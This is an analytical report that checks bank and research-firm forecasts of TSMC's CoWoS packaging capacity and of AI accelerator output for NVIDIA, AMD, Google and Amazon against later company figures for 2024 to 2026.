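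Morgan Stanley also seems to expect Amkor to do more NVIDIA work than JPMorgan did. It assigns Amkor 135,000 NVIDIA wafers for 2026. JPMorgan thought Amkor would package 400,000 to 500,000 H200s that year, which would take 15,000 to 19,000 wafers at Morgan Stanley's 27 chips per wafer. It expected Amkor to gain some other NVIDIA work, such as the Vera CPU, late in the year or in 2027. At TSMC alone, Morgan Stanley gives NVIDIA 680,000 wafers, close to JPMorgan's 700,000.

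### How much is agreement worth?

In March 2026, the research company IDC reported in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026) that TSMC had raised its CoWoS capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month, the number Morgan Stanley had published in January. JPMorgan's figure was 115,000, so the three forecasts were within 10% of one another. This agreement would be good evidence if each forecaster had investigated separately, but a single mistake could appear in all three forecasts if they asked the same suppliers or read one another's work.

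The analysts seem to share sources. JPMorgan also cites supply-chain checks, and it reported that Taiwanese equipment makers expected TSMC to add 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month of CoWoS capacity in 2026. Added to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, that makes 110,000 to 120,000, and JPMorgan's own forecast is in the middle of that range. Equipment makers are an obvious source for any analyst, but they don't always know TSMC's plans. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported in July that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide who would get its next orders.

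Chen attributed the figure of 200,000 wafers a month to "market chatter", but Morgan Stanley had already published the same number for the end of 2027. The bank may have heard it from suppliers, or the suppliers may have been repeating the bank. It is also unclear whether JPMorgan's forecast of 5 million TPUs for 2027 is independent, because it came out about five weeks after Nowak publicised the same number from Chan's team.

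News reports can also make one opinion look like several. In June 2026 TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) repeated a story from Taiwan's Economic Daily News, whose sources were unnamed "institutional investors". 卜 then repeated the story for Chinese readers in *AI算力瓶颈松动？*, alongside capacity figures credited to TrendForce. TrendForce's news desk works separately from its research team, so a reader could easily mistake the investors' opinion for TrendForce's own research.

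DIGITIMES and Morgan Stanley closely agreed in mid-2025, but within about six months Morgan Stanley had raised its forecast for TSMC by a third, from 93,000 wafers a month to 125,000. Both may have described TSMC's plans correctly at the time, and TSMC may then have changed them. But DIGITIMES had also thought a shortage of CoWoS-type capacity fairly unlikely in 2026, and that year TSMC's chief executive said that tight packaging was limiting his customers' growth.

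The forecasters use different models and often disagree, so they are not simply copying one another. In early 2025, after a press report of cuts to NVIDIA's orders, DIGITIMES cited sources inside TSMC who said Blackwell orders were unchanged. Morgan Stanley found that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity, while Nomura thought NVIDIA might cut its CoWoS-S orders by up to 80%. Wccftech wrote that the Morgan Stanley note "aligns with" Nomura's, although the two banks were describing different customers' orders.

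JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley also seem to have disagreed about Marvell. In January 2026, JPMorgan found in its checks that the Trainium project led by Marvell had not entered mass production. That same week, Morgan Stanley estimated Marvell's allocation at 37,000 wafers. It cut that estimate by more than half in May, which brought it closer to JPMorgan's view.

De Vries-Gao checked analysts' estimates against a statement from TSMC, which is a better check than another analyst's forecast. The estimates he collected put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024, and TSMC had told investors that capacity more than doubled between those years. This supports the growth rate, but both estimates could still be too high by the same proportion. The comparison also doesn't test how the wafers were divided among customers. For NVIDIA in 2024, de Vries-Gao's figure was 158,000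 wafers, while Morgan Stanley's later table has 200,000.

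## How well did the estimates predict accelerator output?

A forecast can only be tested if it was published before the output it predicts. The 2024 and 2025 columns in Morgan Stanley's 2026 tables therefore show only how well the team counts past production. The forecasts for those years were made earlier and survive mostly in press summaries. The clearest are for Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in 2025. Some early evidence is also available on the forecasts for 2026.

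### Why packaged chips and shipped chips differ

Morgan Stanley counts chips that go through packaging, while companies usually report what they have sold or installed. Chips are sold about eight weeks after packaging, so when output is growing, more chips are packaged in a year than are sold. For example, the Trainium2 figures in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-component estimates add up to 1.09 million chips sold in 2025. Combined with the delay and Epoch AI's projection for early 2026, they imply that about 1.2 million chips were packaged in 2025.

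Some chips use packaging capacity but are sold months later or never. In April 2025 new US export rules stopped sales of the H20, NVIDIA's chip for China, and NVIDIA wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI estimates that this inventory was 600,000 to 700,000 chips. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X chips for the same reason, then reversed $360 million of the write-down after getting licences and selling some of the chips. At the end of 2025 NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s in stock, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites.

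Packages that fail also use up wafers. This was a bigger problem for CoWoS-L until a change to one of the masks fixed most of it in late 2024.

An allocation can also go unused. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers used 99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 but only 84% in the fourth, while their share of the world's HBM rose to 97%. By then, memory limited accelerator output more than packaging did. In April 2026, Morgan Stanley named HBM and chip substrates as the real constraints, according to Wallstreetcn.

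### Do the past wafer counts hold up?

Epoch AI's wafer estimates are a useful check because they start from chip sales rather than packaging. Epoch AI divides each company's accelerator revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold, adds the company's unsold chips, and calculates how many CoWoS wafers all these chips needed. The figures below are in thousands of wafers.

| | Year | Morgan Stanley | Epoch AI | Morgan Stanley's difference |
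|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2024 | 200 | 187 | +7% |
| NVIDIA | 2025 | 425 | 377 | +13% |
| AMD | 2024 | 40 | 49 | −18% |
| AMD | 2025 | 60 | 55 | +9% |
| Broadcom / Google TPUs | 2024 | 68 | 51 | +33% |
| Broadcom / Google TPUs | 2025 | 85 | 81 | +5% |

Morgan Stanley's estimate of 425,000 wafers for NVIDIA in 2025 includes 35,000 at outside packaging firms. Without them, the estimate is 390,000, which is 3% above Epoch AI's. But Epoch AI counts GPUs regardless of who packaged them, so the outside wafers should be excluded only if they were for other kinds of chip. At least 20,000 of them were probably for GPUs, because they are CoWoS-S, the variant that NVIDIA's older Hopper generation uses. The true gap is therefore between 3% and 13%, and probably nearer 13%. Kuo (2025), in *I conducted an industry survey on TSMC and Nvidia*, had estimated NVIDIA's 2025 orders at TSMC to be about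 370,000 wafers.

Epoch AI's estimate may be too low. Jensen Huang disclosed that NVIDIA had shipped 6 million Blackwell dies outside China through October 2025, which is 3 million GPUs at two dies each. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales estimates gives 2.54 million for the same period. Epoch AI may have assumed prices that were too high or attributed too much revenue to Hopper. At Morgan Stanley's 14 chips per wafer, the additional 460,000 GPUs would need 33,000 wafers. Adding these would bring Epoch AI's count to 410,000 wafers, within 4% of Morgan Stanley's, though TSMC may have packaged some of the added wafers in 2024.

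Morgan Stanley's split of NVIDIA's wafers by variant looks less reliable than the total. Chan and colleagues list all of NVIDIA's 2025 wafers at TSMC as CoWoS-L, which leaves only the 20,000 CoWoS-S wafers at Amkor for Hopper GPUs. At 27 chips per wafer, those would make 540,000 GPUs. But Epoch AI assumes that NVIDIA finished all 700,000 of its unsold H200s during 2025, and NVIDIA was also selling other Hoppers that year. Either TSMC packaged Hoppers that the table leaves out, or many of these Hoppers were made in 2024.

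The comparison for Google is less exact because Broadcom also makes chips for other companies. Meta spent $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, about 12% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue. If Meta also took 12% of Broadcom's wafers, it would account for about 8,000 of the 17,000-wafer gap that year, leaving a real disagreement of about 9,000 wafers. For AMD, the two sources disagree about the direction of the error from one year to the next. AMD doesn't regularly report accelerator revenue separately, and to count AMD's unsold chips, Epoch AI has to assume that accelerators make up anywhere from 15% to 70% of AMD's inventory.

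For Amazon, Morgan Stanley's estimate is higher than Epoch AI's in wafers but lower in chips. Subtracting the other three designers from Epoch AI's overall share for the four leaves roughly 48,000 wafers for Amazon in 2025. Morgan Stanley's two Amazon rows total 65,000, about a third more. But Epoch AI's figure of 1.2 million packaged Trainium2s implies about 25 chips per wafer, while Morgan Stanley assumed 16 for the related Trainium2.5. At 16 per wafer, 65,000 wafers would make 1.04 million chips.

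Epoch AI has also had to make large corrections to its figures. In March 2026 it cut its estimate of the total number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a count, according to its *Changelog*. In another published version of its packaging calculation, which makes different assumptions about unfinished chips and which period's capacity to compare chips with, the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, instead of 87%. A gap of about 10% between Epoch AI's and Morgan Stanley's estimates is therefore too small to show which is wrong.

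### Trainium: the right number, then a chip too early

In November 2024 Morgan Stanley forecast about 400,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for 2025, plus 500,000 to 600,000 of Amazon's Inferentia 2.5 chips. (LongPort's translation gives these as wafers, but they must be chips.) By February 2025 the forecast was 1.1 million Trainium2s and 180,000 Trainium3s. Press accounts of the February figures don't mention Inferentia 2.5, so part of the increase may come from the team counting that chip under another name.

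On 5 February 2026 Amazon (2026) announced in its fourth-quarter results that it had "1.4 million chips landed" for Trainium2. That is a running total since the chip's launch. Epoch AI estimates that about 300,000 of them arrived in 2024, which leaves 1.1 million for 2025, the same as the forecast. The match is a little less exact than it looks:

- Epoch AI took the 2024 share from a chart by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Morgan Stanley had expected 200,000 for 2024, which would leave 1.2 million for 2025.
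- "Landed" could mean delivered or already running.
- The forecast was for production at TSMC, and some chips that TSMC packaged late in 2025 had not reached Amazon by early February.

All of these still give an outcome of about 1.1 million to 1.2 million, so the forecast was at most about 10% too low. It was much closer than Epoch AI's first estimate of 2.5 million, which came out almost a year later.

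The Trainium3 forecast was less accurate. In October 2025 Amazon expected only a preview of the chip by the end of the year and larger volumes in early 2026, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. The general release came in early December (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025, *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, later wrote that Trainium3 "just started shipping at the start of 2026".

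TSMC could still have packaged some of the 180,000 chips in 2025. All 180,000 would need about 10,600 wafers at the team's 17 chips per wafer. The later tables list only 5,000 wafers in 2025 for Alchip, which works on Trainium3, though Annapurna's 60,000 may include a few more for the chip. Amazon hasn't given a number for the chip, so the size of the error is unknown, but the team expected volume production at least several months too soon.

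### Blackwell: 3 million or 5 million?

In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that NVIDIA would use 220,000 processor wafers that year for the B200, the first main Blackwell GPU, according to Tom's Hardware. Assuming about 25 usable dies per wafer, as for the B300, and two dies per GPU, that would make about 2.75 million B200s. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had sold 1.6 million by the end of October, and that the newer B300 made up 63% of its unit sales by the fourth quarter. Even if Epoch AI's count is 15% too low, the B200 fell well short of the forecast. The forecast also included some B300s, so the error for Blackwell as a whole was probably smaller.

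Morgan Stanley's broader estimate of TSMC's chip output is harder to judge. In January 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that they expected TSMC to produce 5.1 million chips in 2025. The same number had appeared in July 2025, so it is at least partly a forecast. It appears above charts of NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks, which hold Blackwell GPUs, but the presentation doesn't list the chips it covers. Another Morgan Stanley forecast from July 2025, summarised by GMT8Press, put NVIDIA's 2026 output at TSMC at 5.4 million chips, 31% more than in 2025. That implies about 4.1 million for 2025, so the 5.1 million figure probably covers a different group of chips.

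If the 5.1 million are all Blackwells, Huang's count looks far too low to match them. Most of the difference is a matter of timing and stock, as a rough calculation shows:

| | Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|
| Shipped outside China through October 2025 | 3.0 million |
| Minus those shipped in 2024 | about 0.2 million |
| Plus those shipped in November and December 2025 | 0.6–0.8 million |
| Plus those packaged but unsold | 1.2–1.6 million |
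| **Packaged in 2025** | **4.6–5.2 million** |

The 2024 figure is NVIDIA's Blackwell revenue of $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, divided by Epoch AI's price range. The figure for November and December assumes 300,000 to 400,000 GPUs a month, compared with an average of 280,000 over the previous ten months, when output was rising. The number of unsold GPUs is the most uncertain part. At the end of January 2026 NVIDIA held $8.8 billion of finished goods and $8.8 billion of unfinished products. The calculation leaves out the H200s, assumes that each Blackwell costs about $7,000 to make, and follows Epoch AI in treating 70% of the unfinished GPUs as already in packaging. It does not account for any Blackwells in stock at the end of 2024, and doing so would lower the total.

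So 5.1 million is possible for Blackwell alone, but it is near the top of the range. If the figure was meant to include Hopper, it was too low, because NVIDIA's unsold H200s and blocked H20s add roughly another million. Only about 3.5 million Blackwells shipped to buyers during the year, so reading 5.1 million as deliveries would overestimate them by almost half.

The same presentation gives 30,000 racks for 2025, an estimate from a different Morgan Stanley team that follows server makers. In September 2024 the bank had expected 60,000 to 70,000 GB200 servers a year, counting both 72-GPU and smaller 36-GPU versions (LongPort). In early 2025 it cut its forecast for the 72-GPU racks from 30,000–35,000 to 20,000–25,000, citing slower growth in Microsoft's spending, according to a machine-translated post on SemiWiki. Judged by the bank's later count of 30,000, the forecast before the cut was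 more accurate.

However, that count includes GPU trays that Wistron, a Taiwanese server maker, had built but that had not yet been assembled into racks and tested. According to a note under the chart, deliveries to customers were lower, so the reduced forecast may have been closer to the number of racks customers received. Thirty thousand racks would hold 2.16 million GPUs, about 60% of the Blackwells NVIDIA shipped in 2025. The rest went into different servers or were still waiting for assembly.

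### The forecasts for 2026

The 2026 forecasts can't be fully tested yet, but company revenue gives some evidence. The May table implies 4.1 million Google TPUs, of which 3.3 million come through Broadcom and 800,000 through MediaTek. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 441,000 TPUs through Broadcom in the first quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 261,000 to 628,000. It started with Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for its second fiscal quarter, subtracted networking chips, and assumed that Google accounted for 85% of the rest.

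At a constant 441,000 a quarter, Broadcom would supply fewer than 1.8 million TPUs in a year, little more than half of what Morgan Stanley's table implies. To match the table, allowing for the eight-week delay, shipments would have to grow by about 30% every quarter until early 2027. Across Epoch AI's range, the required growth is about 13% to 58% a quarter. By comparison, Amazon's Trainium2 shipments grew by about 17% a quarter in 2025. Growth of 30% is plausible while Google is moving to new chips and TSMC is adding packaging lines, but the first-quarter data don't show that it happened. The estimate of 800,000 for MediaTek is more doubtful, because the team's April shipment forecast was only half that.

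The table implies 1.7 million Trainium3s for Amazon. In February, Amazon expected customers to commit to nearly all of its Trainium3 supply by the middle of the year, so any shortfall is unlikely to come from weak demand. Amazon (2026) reported in July that its cloud sales grew by 37% in the second quarter, but those sales include much more than Trainium. AMD's AI chip revenue fell between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. That decline is weak evidence about the team's forecast, because more than 80% of the AMD accelerators in it are MI400s, a new generation.

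The forecast of 2 million H200s was the riskiest, because it depended on sales to China. Chan and colleagues were unsure in January, when they wrote of "shipments of Nvidia H200, if any". NVIDIA already had 700,000 in stock. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that US export licences require evidence that the sales won't reduce the chip capacity available to American customers. Making 2 million in a year would mean about 500,000 a quarter, fewer than the roughly 680,000 NVIDIA sold in the last quarter of 2024, when the H200 was its main product.

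A similar expectation had already proved wrong. In July 2025 the team reported plans for up to a million more H20s, but Epoch AI's sales estimates include no exports of that chip after April of that year.

In June 2026, the team cut NVIDIA's allocation by 95,000 wafers, more than the 75,000 it had assigned to the H200, although some or all of the cut may have fallen on CPUs and network chips. If the H200 lost its whole allocation, the implied output for 2026 fell by 2 million chips, or 11% of all the chips in the May table, while the figures for Blackwell and Rubin stayed the same.
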